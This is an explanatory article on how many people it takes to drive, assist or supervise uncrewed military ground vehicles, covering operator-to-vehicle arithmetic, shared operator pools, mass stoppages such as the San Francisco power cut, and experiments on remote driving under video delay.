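# Safety Drivers, Remote Operators and Staffing of Uncrewed Military Ground Vehicles

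## Who drives an uncrewed military vehicle, and from where

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), or ground robot, is a land vehicle that can move with nobody aboard. A remote operator or software drives it. Armies are buying or testing them to carry supplies, bring back the wounded, breach minefields and fire weapons. The vehicles range from small carriers that hold less than a ton to heavy cargo trucks fitted with sensors and a computer.

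An uncrewed vehicle has no crew inside, but people may still operate or supervise it from outside. In the summer of 2022, the US Army tested its robotic combat vehicles at Fort Hood, Texas. These vehicles are meant to move and shoot alongside crewed units. A safety observer followed each one during the tests, according to Military Times' *Stop following me! Army seeks safe path to truly autonomous vehicles* (2022).

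Armies want fewer drivers partly because driving supply vehicles is dangerous. *Automating Army Convoys* traces the idea of supply convoys with few or no people in them to the start of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when roadside bombs killed and wounded many soldiers and civilians. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, drones have made even ordinary movement dangerous well behind the front. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* (2026) describes a "kill zone" in which a resupply run can be as dangerous as direct combat. According to War on the Rocks, the number of Ukrainian units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026.

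Armies short of soldiers also want to free drivers for other work. El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases* reported in November 2026 that soldiers on American bases often leave training to drive troops or haul supplies around the post. Taking soldiers off the road to protect them from bombs and drones does not necessarily reduce the number of soldiers needed overall.

### Trucks that keep their cab

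Many of the army trucks in this field are driver-optional, meaning they have a normal cab and either a soldier or software can drive them. The US Army calls such trucks "optionally manned", and its main example is the Palletized Load System, a heavy flatbed cargo truck made by Oshkosh. Defence Blog quotes the Army as saying that such a truck can lead a line of automated trucks or follow in one. According to Microwave Journal, Oshkosh designed its automation kit to work with or without a soldier aboard and in three modes: following a lead truck, autonomous driving, and remote driving.

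A truck marketed as uncrewed can still travel with a soldier inside. Army Times' *Robot truck convoys?* (2021) reported that soldiers at Fort Polk, Louisiana, had "ridden along" while robots drove their convoys for at least 2,000 "unmanned miles". The Army has since chosen Carnegie Robotics to automate these heavy trucks and aims to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.

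Some newer designs cannot be driven from inside. New Atlas' *US Army backs stealthy robotic trucks to transform military logistics* describes a planned family of supply trucks with no cab and no manual steering. If the software fails on a muddy slope, nobody can climb in and drive the truck out.

### From the driver's seat to a distant screen

The safety driver sits in the driver's seat, watches both the road and the automation, and takes over when the automation fails. Most of the industry uses definitions from SAE, an engineering body. According to a chart of SAE's driving-automation levels in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), people using driver-support features are still driving, even with their feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. How long they have to react depends on the hazard. More capable systems give some notice. At SAE's level 3, where software does all the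 driving but may hand it back, the system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after it signals for a person to take over (SAE International, 2016).

A safety driver on a supply route faces the same enemy fire as any other driver. RAND, a US research organisation, still recommended putting one in each follower truck as a first step, a concept it called "minimally manned". RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) explains that the whole convoy becomes vulnerable when one automated truck halts at an obstacle it cannot handle, and that a soldier already in the seat can get the truck moving. Developers usually present the safety driver as temporary. Brooks (2017), in *Driverless shuttle at Fort Bragg paving the way for Army innovation*, reported that officials there expected to take the safety driver out of a small hospital shuttle within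 a few months. In the base trials of November 2026, each self-driving vehicle was again to carry a safety driver during testing.

In a leader-follower convoy, soldiers drive the first truck, which leaves a trail of electronic "breadcrumbs" that automated trucks steer along. The automated trucks do little beyond repeating its path, and Army Times noted that they will not stop at a stop sign on their own. The lead driver sees the road through a windscreen and reacts at normal driving speed, but if the driver chooses a bad route, the automated trucks follow it too. The lead driver is as exposed as before, but fewer people ride in the trucks behind.

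Some operators work from further back, in a crewed control vehicle near their ground robots. They watch the robots' camera and sensor feeds and steer, set routes or pick targets. How fast they must act depends on the task. Their distance from the robots gives them some protection, but a vehicle close enough to control robots in a fight is generally within range of drones and artillery.

In remote driving, often called teleoperation, a person who may be miles away steers, accelerates and brakes continuously by video. This is ordinary driving with a narrower view and a delay, so the driver can never look away for long. The Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, studied the practice on public roads. Its paper *Remote driving* lists lost connections, poor awareness of the surroundings, fatigue, motion sickness and hostile takeover of the vehicle among the problems.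 In the short term, the Commission advised requiring a safety driver in the vehicle as well, so each car would need two drivers unless the operator had a special exemption.

Remote driving is also harder in war. Video needs a lot of bandwidth, and an enemy may be able to detect the transmission, as an executive of the autonomy company Forterra explained in Dnes.bg's *Новият план на Пентагона*. As alternatives, he described sending the vehicle short commands, much like text messages, and giving it preset routes. Both require a vehicle that can drive itself.

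In remote assistance, the vehicle drives itself and a distant person answers questions or approves a path on request. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) compares the terms that companies, researchers and governments use. Under the SAE definition it reports, the software performs the driving task throughout and the human has no real-time deadline. The companies surveyed gave the assistant quite different amounts to do. At Argo AI the assistant only authorised actions the car had recommended, while in Nissan's system a "mobility manager" gave the stopped car a path to follow.

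Supervisory control is the loosest arrangement. A person sets goals, watches one or more self-driving vehicles and steps in when needed. Bogdoll and colleagues recount that the engineer Thomas Sheridan had described it by 1989 as an arrangement in which the human intermittently communicates goals, constraints and suggestions, and the machine reports back on progress and difficulties. Truck News' *American Rheinmetall taps Harbinger platform for Army autonomous logistics vehicles* describes a current military version, a supply vehicle that soldiers direct by voice. The supervisor might be in a headquarters or on foot a few hundred metres from the enemy, so the role alone does not determine how exposed they are to danger.

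It also does not settle how fast the supervisor must react, and the definitions of driving matter here for staffing. The British standards body counts a person as driving remotely if they monitor the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" (BSI, 2023). Somebody who watches four robots, ready to press the stop button, is driving four vehicles at once by that test. A supervisor can react more slowly only if the vehicles can keep themselves safe in the meantime.

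### A truck meets a flooded track

Suppose a supply truck travelling alone at night reaches a dip in the track that rain has flooded. The water could be ten centimetres deep or a metre and a half.

When a remotely driven truck comes to water, the driver slows down and has to judge the depth from a flat image on a screen. If the driver decides to cross, every steering correction travels over the radio link. If the link breaks halfway across, the truck is in the water with nobody steering, and it does whatever its designers programmed it to do when the link is lost.

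Under remote assistance, the truck stops by itself at the edge of the dip and sends the assistant a picture with a question. The assistant can take two minutes to study the picture and the map, and perhaps ask a drone crew to look. The assistant then approves the crossing or draws a path around the dip, and the truck drives itself. If the link drops for ten seconds, the truck is delayed by about ten seconds, although even a short delay may be dangerous when drones are overhead.

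A supervisor manages the vehicle's task more than the details of its driving. For example, a supervisor might order a truck to make a delivery to a position before dawn. If the map shows that the truck has slowed, the supervisor can reroute it along a ridge or assign the delivery to another truck. Between these decisions, the supervisor is free to attend to something else.

All of this assumes that the truck detects the water as a hazard. The vehicle-safety specialist Philip Koopman, quoted in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, said the danger of remote assistance is a vehicle that should have called for help but is "driving confused without realizing it". If the software mistakes still water for flat ground, the truck drives in without alerting the remote assistant. A supervisor would catch the mistake only by happening to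 look at that truck at that moment. A remote driver would already be watching, but might still misjudge the depth. So the time that people save with remote assistance or supervision depends on how well the vehicle detects situations it can't handle.

### Attention, people and exposure

Claims about saving manpower mix up three quantities. Attention per vehicle is the share of one person's working time that a vehicle takes up. People per vehicle is all the staff a vehicle needs, including other shifts, mechanics and guards. Exposure is how many people are within reach of enemy fire, and for how long. It differs from casualties, which also depend on armour, luck and the enemy's aim.

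In an invented example of how staffing can differ, a forward position needs one vehicle on the road day and night. An ordinary truck needs two alternating crews, each with a driver and a commander in the cab, and one mechanic. A remotely driven robot needs a driver and a second person to read the map and the drone pictures. They work in three shifts because screen work is tiring. The robot also needs one technician for the vehicle and one for the radios. A self-driving robot needs the same two technicians, but only one assistant per shift, who helps it for six minutes in an hour.

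| Arrangement | Attention per vehicle | People per vehicle | People on the road per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | two people, all the time | 5 | 2 |
| Remotely driven robot | two people, all the time | 8 | 0 |
| Self-driving robot with its own assistant | one person, 6 minutes an hour | 5 | 0 |
| Four self-driving robots that share an assistant | one person, 6 minutes an hour | 2.75 | 0 |

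Remote driving takes people off the road but raises the staff from five to eight. Better software then cuts the attention each vehicle needs to a small fraction of the time, but the staff only falls back to five, because somebody still has to sit at the console for the other 54 minutes of each hour. Sharing the assistant among vehicles does save staff, although the number of technicians does not fall with the workload. The zeros in the last column also need care, because if the operators sit in a dugout within drone range, some of the exposure remains even though nobody is on the road.

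A convoy can have more guards than drivers. *Autonomous transportation* (Henry, 2018) describes a standard US convoy escort of four protection vehicles, each with a driver, a commander and a gunner. Automating the cargo trucks does not by itself remove the need for these twelve soldiers.

The Army and its suppliers have promised different things at different times. Oshkosh's *Using autonomous technology to protect our soldiers* says that leader-follower trucks need fewer people for the same work. But *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021), written by three Army authors including the commander of the company testing the trucks, states that the Army was not developing the technology to reduce the number of soldiers in truck companies. The Army wanted better protection and more cargo moved. Freed drivers would rest or crew the protection vehicles, though a driver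 who moved to a gun truck in the same convoy would still be on the road. For the successor programme, a general quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025) expected truck companies to raise sustained cargo throughput by 50 percent.

More cargo can also mean more trips. A two-person crew that makes three runs spends as many soldier-hours on the road as three two-person crews that make one run each.

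An operator-to-vehicle ratio compares the number of people needed to operate a group of vehicles with the number of vehicles, so 2:1 means two people for one vehicle. The "1:4" in Johnson and colleagues' article instead counts trucks, one leader and four followers. The lead truck carries two soldiers, so the operator-to-vehicle ratio is 2:5. The article's goal for the 2030s is three soldiers in an armoured lead vehicle with nine cargo trucks behind, a ratio of 3:10. Neither ratio includes the next shift, the mechanics or any separate escort.

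### Where the evidence comes from

No single kind of study measures all three quantities. Theoretical calculations use how long a vehicle can go without help, and how long each bout of help lasts, to estimate how many vehicles one person could keep moving. The result is usually an upper limit, and it is only as accurate as those two numbers. Laboratory experiments can vary one thing at a time, such as video delay, and measure its effect on driving, but their volunteers are rarely tired and never under fire. Reports of vehicles that lost their control link show that a failure can happen and sometimes why, but seldom how often, because hardly anyone publishes uneventful runs.

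Simulations with soldiers come closer to the real task. In a September 2026 Army Research Laboratory study, 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a simulated formation of one control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and drones against a human-controlled enemy. The soldiers' ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions grew more complex, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). This is encouraging about attention, but it is little evidence of how many people each vehicle needs, because simulated robots don't have mechanical failures such as thrown tracks.

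Field trials test vehicles on real terrain. Evaluators at a US Army competition in Hawaii in November 2026 found that some supply robots carried their weight too high to stay stable, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*. But trials also involve helpers whom a unit at war would not have, such as the observers at Fort Hood, and a headcount taken at a trial can overstate or understate the staff such a unit would need.

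Fleets in daily use are the best source of information on shifts, repairs and recovery, to the extent that their owners disclose it. Ukraine's ground robots provide the military record, while civilian robotaxis provide a longer record of remote assistance in peaceful conditions. For types of convoy that no army yet runs, the only estimates come from models that compare crew arrangements. Researchers can use these models to count how many soldiers a new arrangement would take off the road, but estimating lives saved also requires assumptions about how often the enemy attacks, which vehicles they target and how they respond once they learn that most of the cabs are empty.

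## The arithmetic of one operator and many vehicles

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can keep working at once. Researchers first calculated it from just two lengths of time, and most later corrections have lowered the estimate.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can be ignored before its average effectiveness falls to the lowest level its designer accepts. The idea comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They describe a simple robot that travels on a compass bearing until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The longer its user ignores it, the more likely it is to have stopped, so its average effectiveness falls with time. Denser obstacles shorten neglect time, so a figure measured on a highway is of little use to a buyer who plans to run the vehicle on a forest track.

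Interaction time (IT) is how long a person must attend to a vehicle before leaving it alone. Olsen and Goodrich divide this work into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. Most of the work is mental. For example, an operator who switches to a truck's front camera sees the road ahead but has to remember or look up what is beside and behind the truck.

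Each vehicle therefore takes up a share of the operator's time equal to IT / (NT + IT). For a person driving an ordinary car the neglect time is close to zero and the share is close to one. Fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the "plus one" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. While one robot runs unattended, the operator has time for NT / IT interactions with other robots, and the unattended robot is the extra one.

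Two hypothetical examples, with the same operator and screen, show how much the number of vehicles per operator can vary. A truck on a good road runs for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, which gives 600 / 30 + 1 = 21 trucks for one operator. A robot driving off-road runs for 1 minute and then needs the same 30 seconds, which gives 60 / 30 + 1 = 3 robots.

Mixed fleets fare worse than one would expect from the separate figures for each vehicle type. Crandall and colleagues call a team feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Under this rule, a fleet with one off-road robot, whose neglect time is one minute, can include only two trucks. An operator who returned to the robot every minute and helped two trucks in each gap could look after the robot and 14 trucks, but only if the trucks needed help in turn.

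### Testing the formula on people

Neglect time proved hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first put simulated robots at random places in a maze, gave them random goals and timed how long they kept going. These times were much longer than the times people left the robots alone in practice. Users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early. They also distrusted the robots and gave them short, safe goals.

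Olsen and Wood switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets a new command. Fan-out is then AT / IT. This matches the earlier formula if the vehicle keeps moving while the operator helps it. If the vehicle stands still during the help, as a truck under remote assistance often does, the "plus one" no longer applies, and the operator in the example has 20 trucks moving and one stopped.

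Olsen and Wood then ran races in which eight people at a time competed for cash prizes, each with 18 simulated robots and 10 targets to find. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at once. When obstacles covered 35 percent of the maze, people kept 1.5 of the simplest robots active, compared with 5.1 of a type that could plan a path around nearby obstacles. When obstacles covered 22 percent, the average rose only to 1.8 for the simplest robots but to 9.1 for the more capable type. The simulated robots could not crash, and Olsen and Wood expected users to trust real ones less.

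Crandall and colleagues found that, in simulation, a robot following a list of waypoints still worked at about 40 percent of capacity after 30 seconds without operator attention, while robots steered by joystick or told only what to do at the next junction had dropped to zero or near it. In a condemned building, a real robot following waypoints lost part of this advantage because its estimate of its own position was not always accurate.

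Designers still use the formula as a starting point. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising drones, put interactions for the longer tasks at roughly 38 to 51 seconds and estimated that one pilot could handle about 10 drones. It then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

### Adding the time that vehicles wait

The basic formula keeps the operator busy every second. It also has each vehicle call for help at the exact moment when the operator is free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT):

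fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is helping another one or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. In one experiment, twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated attack drones with one of four levels of software support. Once a person turned to a drone in trouble, solving the problem took 81.5 seconds on average. A drone that had to queue waited 35 seconds. When the person did not realise that a drone needed help, the average delay was 263.7 seconds.

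Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent. The 36 percent drop came with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds. One kind of support highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the overall size of the waits is more reliable than the ranking of the versions.

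In the invented example, waiting pulls the numbers down quickly:

| Average waiting time per call | Trucks on a good road | Robots off-road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 3 |
| 10 seconds in the queue, 20 unnoticed | 11 | 2 |
| 30 seconds in the queue, 60 unnoticed | 6 | 1.5 |

A result of 1.5 means that an operator can handle one robot and has time left over, but not enough for a second. The waits in the table are modest. If an operator overlooked one call in ten for as long as Cummings and Mitchell's volunteers did, that alone would add 26 seconds to the average wait.

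Waiting time also depends on the size of the fleet, so a planner cannot treat it as a constant. Suppose the trucks' running times and the time each needs for help vary randomly around their averages (both following exponential distributions). Under standard queueing theory, trucks sharing one operator then wait about 95 seconds on average in a fleet of 21, with three or four at a standstill at any moment. In a fleet of 11, the average wait is 23 seconds. The formula would allow 12 trucks if the wait stayed at 23 seconds, but adding a twelfth lengthens the wait enough to bring the answer back to 11. Random timing alone therefore roughly halves the basic number, from 21 to 11, even if the operator notices every call at once.

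Operators also need some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Later experiments on workload test this limit more directly. With the limit applied, the basic formula gives at most 14 trucks or two off-road robots per operator.

### Longer neglect or a better screen

If trucks never wait for help, doubling the neglect time and halving the interaction time are equally useful, and either raises the truck operator's limit from 21 trucks to 41. When trucks do wait, doubling the neglect time helps more. With 30 seconds of waiting and 30 seconds of help, the operator can handle 11 trucks. Doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes raises that to 21. A better screen that halves the interaction time to 15 seconds raises it only to 14, or to 16 if the part of the wait spent in the queue also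 halves. Even if help took no time, the 30-second wait would limit the operator to 21 trucks. Once interactions are short, most of the remaining time passes before help starts, so reducing the number of calls helps more than shortening each one.

A screen can still help by showing trouble sooner. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes software that uses short status messages from self-driving vehicles to identify those likely to need a remote operator. Olsen and Goodrich had foreseen a weakness in such ranking. If the software ranks robots by lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel stays at the top of the list, though the best course may be to abandon it.

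The easiest way to lengthen neglect time is to drive slowly, but this lets an operator handle more vehicles without necessarily delivering more cargo. When Olsen and Wood cut their simplest robots to a third of their top speed, fan-out rose from 0.9 to 2.5, but the ground covered per operator (the number of active robots multiplied by their speed) hardly changed. With a somewhat smarter type of robot, slowing down reduced the ground covered per operator.

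More capable software can also need more elaborate instructions. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that works alone for a long time but accepts orders only as statements in formal logic, which take so long to write that the operator gains nothing. And if soldiers don't trust the software, they will step in early, however capable it is.

Operators also get bored during long quiet spells and lose track of what their vehicles are doing. If better software removes only the easy calls, the remaining calls will take longer to resolve on average.

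### A shared pool of operators

Instead of giving each operator a fixed set of trucks, an army could send every call to whoever is free. The pool then works like a telephone call centre. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses a standard formula from that field for the share of vehicles that need a supervisor and find none free. Let *a* be the average number of calls in progress if everyone got help at once, and *k* the number of operators on duty:

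share finding nobody free = (aᵏ / k!) / (1 + a + a² / 2! + … + aᵏ / k!)

The planner decides what share is tolerable and takes the smallest *k* that meets it.

If 42 of the invented trucks each call about every ten and a half minutes, the pool gets four calls a minute. Each call takes half a minute, so the calls would keep two operators constantly busy, and two is also the number the basic formula gives. The table shows why two is too few. Its middle column follows the formula, in which a vehicle that finds no operator free goes without help. The last column assumes that trucks wait in the queue until an operator answers.

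| Operators on duty | Find nobody free, calls not queued | Find nobody free, calls queued |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | queue keeps growing |
| 3 | 21% | 44% |
| 4 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 4% | 6% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

With six operators on duty, the operator-to-vehicle ratio is 1:7, and the operators are idle two-thirds of the time. That idle time keeps waits short. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo likewise suggest that operators who share robots may do better when they work below full capacity.

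Larger pools of operators need proportionally less spare capacity. To keep the share in the middle column under 1 percent, 42 trucks need seven operators, while 420 trucks need 30. A company with a dozen vehicles gets little of this benefit unless it shares operators with other units, perhaps over longer radio links.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, found the same economy of scale for civilian cars. Drivers in the Los Angeles area cover about 2.1 times as many miles as those around Minneapolis, but in the model Los Angeles required only 1.8 times the staff. A remote pool also became preferable to a safety driver in every car once a taxi fleet reached about 1,000 vehicles. But those cars needed help only once in about 5,200 miles (8,400 kilometres), by their maker's count, while the hypothetical truck, travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, calls for help roughly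 every seven kilometres.

Real neglect times are mostly secret. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). But Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo and six other companies did not tell a US senator how often their assistants step in. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 assistants are more than enough or barely enough.

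Pooling remote drivers can save people even when fan-out is one, meaning each driver handles only one vehicle at a time. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled trucks that need a remote driver whenever they move. In the simulation, 125 remote drivers did the work of 250 ordinary ones because they could switch to other trucks between trips, when an ordinary driver would have waited with the truck. Military trucks also spend time loading, but an army that sends them all out at dusk loses this advantage because every truck needs a driver at once.

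A pool of operators that is large enough on average may still be too small at the busiest hour. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) therefore calculates two staffing levels, one that covers every call at the day's peak and another that meets a chosen reliability over the long run.

### When many vehicles call at once

All these calculations treat calls for help as independent, meaning that one truck's call doesn't change the chance of another's. In war that is often false, because an ambush, jamming or a sudden thaw can stop a whole column.

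Daw and colleagues modelled staffing for calls that arrive in batches. In their model one car's call creates many tasks at once, but they note that a tight group of vehicles could also produce batches. Doubling the batch size doubles the staff needed, and a planner who treats batches as merely a higher rate of single calls always ends up with too few people. For the 42 trucks, the average workload is two operators whether calls come singly or in batches, but the standard deviation rises from 1.4 for single calls to 3.3 for batches of ten. A rough rule of staffing to two standard deviations above the average gives five operators for single calls and nine for batches of ten. Daw and colleagues caution that this sort of approximation is unreliable when calls are rare, as those from large ambushes would be.

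A civilian example comes from San Francisco, where a power cut hit nearly a third of the city on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a "concentrated spike" of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams. The company had introduced the checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

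The outage also took down mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The same event multiplied the calls and damaged the networks needed to answer them. Jamming can do the same to an army, and extra operators can't help if the link is down.

Suppose satellite navigation jamming stops all of one operator's trucks at once but leaves the radio link intact. The operator still needs 30 seconds for each truck and handles them one at a time.

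| Trucks per operator | Average wait before help starts | Wait of the last truck | Still standing after 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 0 |
| 11 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 |
| 21 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 |

With 21 trucks, the first one is due to call again just as the last one moves off, so the operator never gets ahead.

Fan-out treats a waiting vehicle only as lost working time. This is doubtful even in a city, where *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes stopped self-driving cars that needed emergency crews to contact the remote staff or switch off the automation. Near the front, a drone may find a stationary truck within minutes, and the operator can't make up for a destroyed truck by working faster later. Crandall and colleagues based their calculations on average performance, but suggested that designers could instead require 90 percent confidence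 that the robot won't fail. That standard seems better for supply trucks threatened by drones.

A unit that expects its trucks to stop together can replace neglect time with the longest halt it will accept:

vehicles per operator = longest acceptable wait / IT + 1

If no truck may wait more than a minute for help, one operator can handle only three trucks, however long they normally run unaided. The fleet of 42 would need 14 operators, compared with six if calls come at random. If each truck needs two minutes of help because it is under fire, every truck needs its own operator.

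Links between vehicles' tasks sometimes help the operator. In one of Crandall and colleagues' experiments, any of three robots could collect any target. On the hardest maps, people posted robots in different areas and ignored those with nothing to do, and so did better than the theory predicted.

An operator can also direct many vehicles with one command, as when Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park during the power cut. An order to turn back might free a whole column in 30 seconds if every truck can carry it out safely, which may not be possible on a narrow track. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so the order in which they moved mattered. An operator with 11 trucks nose to tail would have to start with the one at the back.

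## Experiments on remote driving with delayed and degraded video

A remote driver sees the road as it was a fraction of a second ago, and the vehicle takes a further fraction of a second to respond to the steering wheel. Engineers call this delay latency. Researchers have tested how much latency people can tolerate, mostly in driving simulators, and have reported limits from about 150 milliseconds (ms) to 300 ms or more. Many of these limits are compatible, because the studies count different parts of the delay and test different speeds.

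### Where half a second goes

Video latency runs from an event in front of the camera to its appearance on the driver's screen. Command latency runs from the driver's hand movement to the vehicle's response. Added together, they give the full round trip, apart from the driver's own reaction time. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both on a parked research car in Luxembourg. The driver's station was in a nearby building, and commercial mobile networks carried the signals. Over 5G the round trip averaged 499 ms:

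| Step | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Driver's steering wheel reports its position | 5 ms |
| Computers at both ends process the command | 20 ms |
| Network carries the command | 10 ms |
| Steering motor responds | 270 ms |
| Camera captures and delivers the picture | 120 ms |
| Computer in the car prepares and compresses the video | 39 ms |
| Network carries the video | 15 ms |
| Computer at the station unpacks the video | 11 ms |
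| Screen shows it | 8 ms |

Provost and colleagues estimated the camera and steering-motor figures by subtraction, so they are less certain than the rest. But the network accounts for only about 25 ms of the total, so a faster radio would barely reduce this car's delay. A better camera and a quicker steering motor could reduce it a lot. Delay over satellite links can reach two seconds or more, according to *Long Distance Teleoperation*, a page from NREC, Carnegie Mellon University's robotics engineering centre.

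If a driver takes one second to recognise a hazard and brake, a truck at 30 km/h covers 8.3 metres in that time, whether the driver is in the cab or remote. A half-second round-trip delay adds another 4.2 metres for the remote driver.

### Why delay makes a vehicle weave

The distance a vehicle covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, a vehicle travels 2.5 metres during a 300 ms delay.

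| Delay | At 10 km/h | At 30 km/h | At 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 2.5 m |
| 300 ms | 0.8 m | 2.5 m | 5.0 m |
| 500 ms | 1.4 m | 4.2 m | 8.3 m |
| 2 seconds | 5.6 m | 16.7 m | 33.3 m |

If the video alone is 300 ms late, the truck is already 2.5 metres beyond the position shown on the screen. If 300 ms is the round-trip delay, the truck travels 2.5 metres before the driver can see the effect of turning the wheel.

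Late braking adds this distance once, but late steering can cause a series of errors. Suppose a truck drifts to the left and the driver steers right. For half a second the picture shows no change, so the driver steers further right. By the time the screen shows the truck coming back, it has turned too far, and the driver has to correct to the left, again too late.

Ji, Avedisov and colleagues, in *Fundamental Rules of Teleoperated Driving with Network Latency on Curvy Roads*, analysed this with a mathematical model in which a formula does the steering. They combined delay and speed into a single number:

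scaled delay = delay × speed / wheelbase

The wheelbase is the distance between the axles, so the scaled delay is how many wheelbases the car travels before a command takes effect. Doubling the speed therefore does as much harm as doubling the delay. In the simplest case of their equations, with a straight path and steering that corrects only the car's heading, the car settles down only if

steering gain × scaled delay < π/2 (about 1.57)

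Steering gain is how many degrees the front wheels turn for each degree the car points off course. With a gain of one and the model's wheelbase of 2.73 metres, the car becomes unstable above about 31 km/h with a half-second delay and 62 km/h with a quarter-second delay. The limit is lower if the steering also corrects the car's sideways position, as a real driver must, and a bend can lower it further. In one of Ji and colleagues' simulations with a half-second delay, the car followed both a straight line and a tight circle at 10 km/h. At 20 km/h it weaved along the straight line before settling, and it never settled on the circle.

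Human drivers can learn to steer more gently, which lowers the gain in a way the formula does not account for. Experiments with volunteers show how much this helps.

### What drivers do under delay

In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) tested delay and poor video together. Their 25 volunteers drove a simulated car through situations that self-driving software can fail to handle, such as roadworks and a faulty railway crossing. The researchers added 100 or 300 ms of delay and compressed the video to 2,000 or 500 kilobits per second. Each volunteer also drove once with video at 9,000 kilobits per second and no added delay. The simulator already had a round-trip delay of 413 ms, so the total delays in the 100 and 300 ms conditions were about 500 and 700 ms.

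With the longer delay, drivers reversed their steering more often and crashed 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. Average speeds stayed between about 20 and 23 km/h across the four combinations, with no reliable difference. With 300 ms added and the clearer video, drivers kept within 2 km/h of their speed under the best conditions. With the same delay and the poorer video, they were reliably slower. This is a reason to protect picture quality when a link is already slow, although the study found no reliable sign that delay and poor video worsen each other's effects on driving. The paper also reports that heart rate rose under strain, but its table shows increases in both heart rate and the time between beats, which can't both be right.

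The Munich study cannot show where the decline begins, because even its best condition had more than 400 ms of delay. Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) looked for that point in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*. Twenty people drove a simulated double lane change between cones, five times at each of seven delays from 0 to 900 ms. Their average path error stayed level up to 300 ms. It was about a fifth higher at 400 ms than with no delay, 60 percent higher at 500 ms and more than three times as high at 900 ms.

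Lim and colleagues recommend caution at delays of 300 ms or more. In their statistical tests, however, the error was reliably larger than with no delay only at 500 ms and above, which supports a looser limit. Drivers slowed down as the delay rose to 300 ms, taking 6.6 seconds over the measured stretch instead of 5.4. At 900 ms they took only 3.4 seconds, apparently because they had given up on the cones and were just driving to the finish. Long driving experience did not help at that delay, though only four of the volunteers had driven for more than ten years.

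Drivers can't slow down in advance for a hazard they don't expect. In *Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six trained staff members remotely drive a simulated car while another car cut in front of it. The study's 51 volunteers were passengers. The researchers compared a connection with a round-trip delay under 50 ms to one whose delay averaged 300 ms and varied by 100 ms either way, and which lost 2 percent of its data packets.

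On the bad connection, the share of large steering inputs rose from 55 to 76 percent. Driving was already worse before the emergency, with the car crossing lane markings an average of 24 times in the minute before the cut-in, instead of 15. After the cut-in, operators with a good connection looked around more widely than before, while those with a bad one narrowed their gaze, which would be dangerous for someone driving a supply truck past more than one hazard. But there were only six operators, and the researchers chose these measures from 1,422 candidates partly because they differed between the two connections, so some of the differences may be chance.

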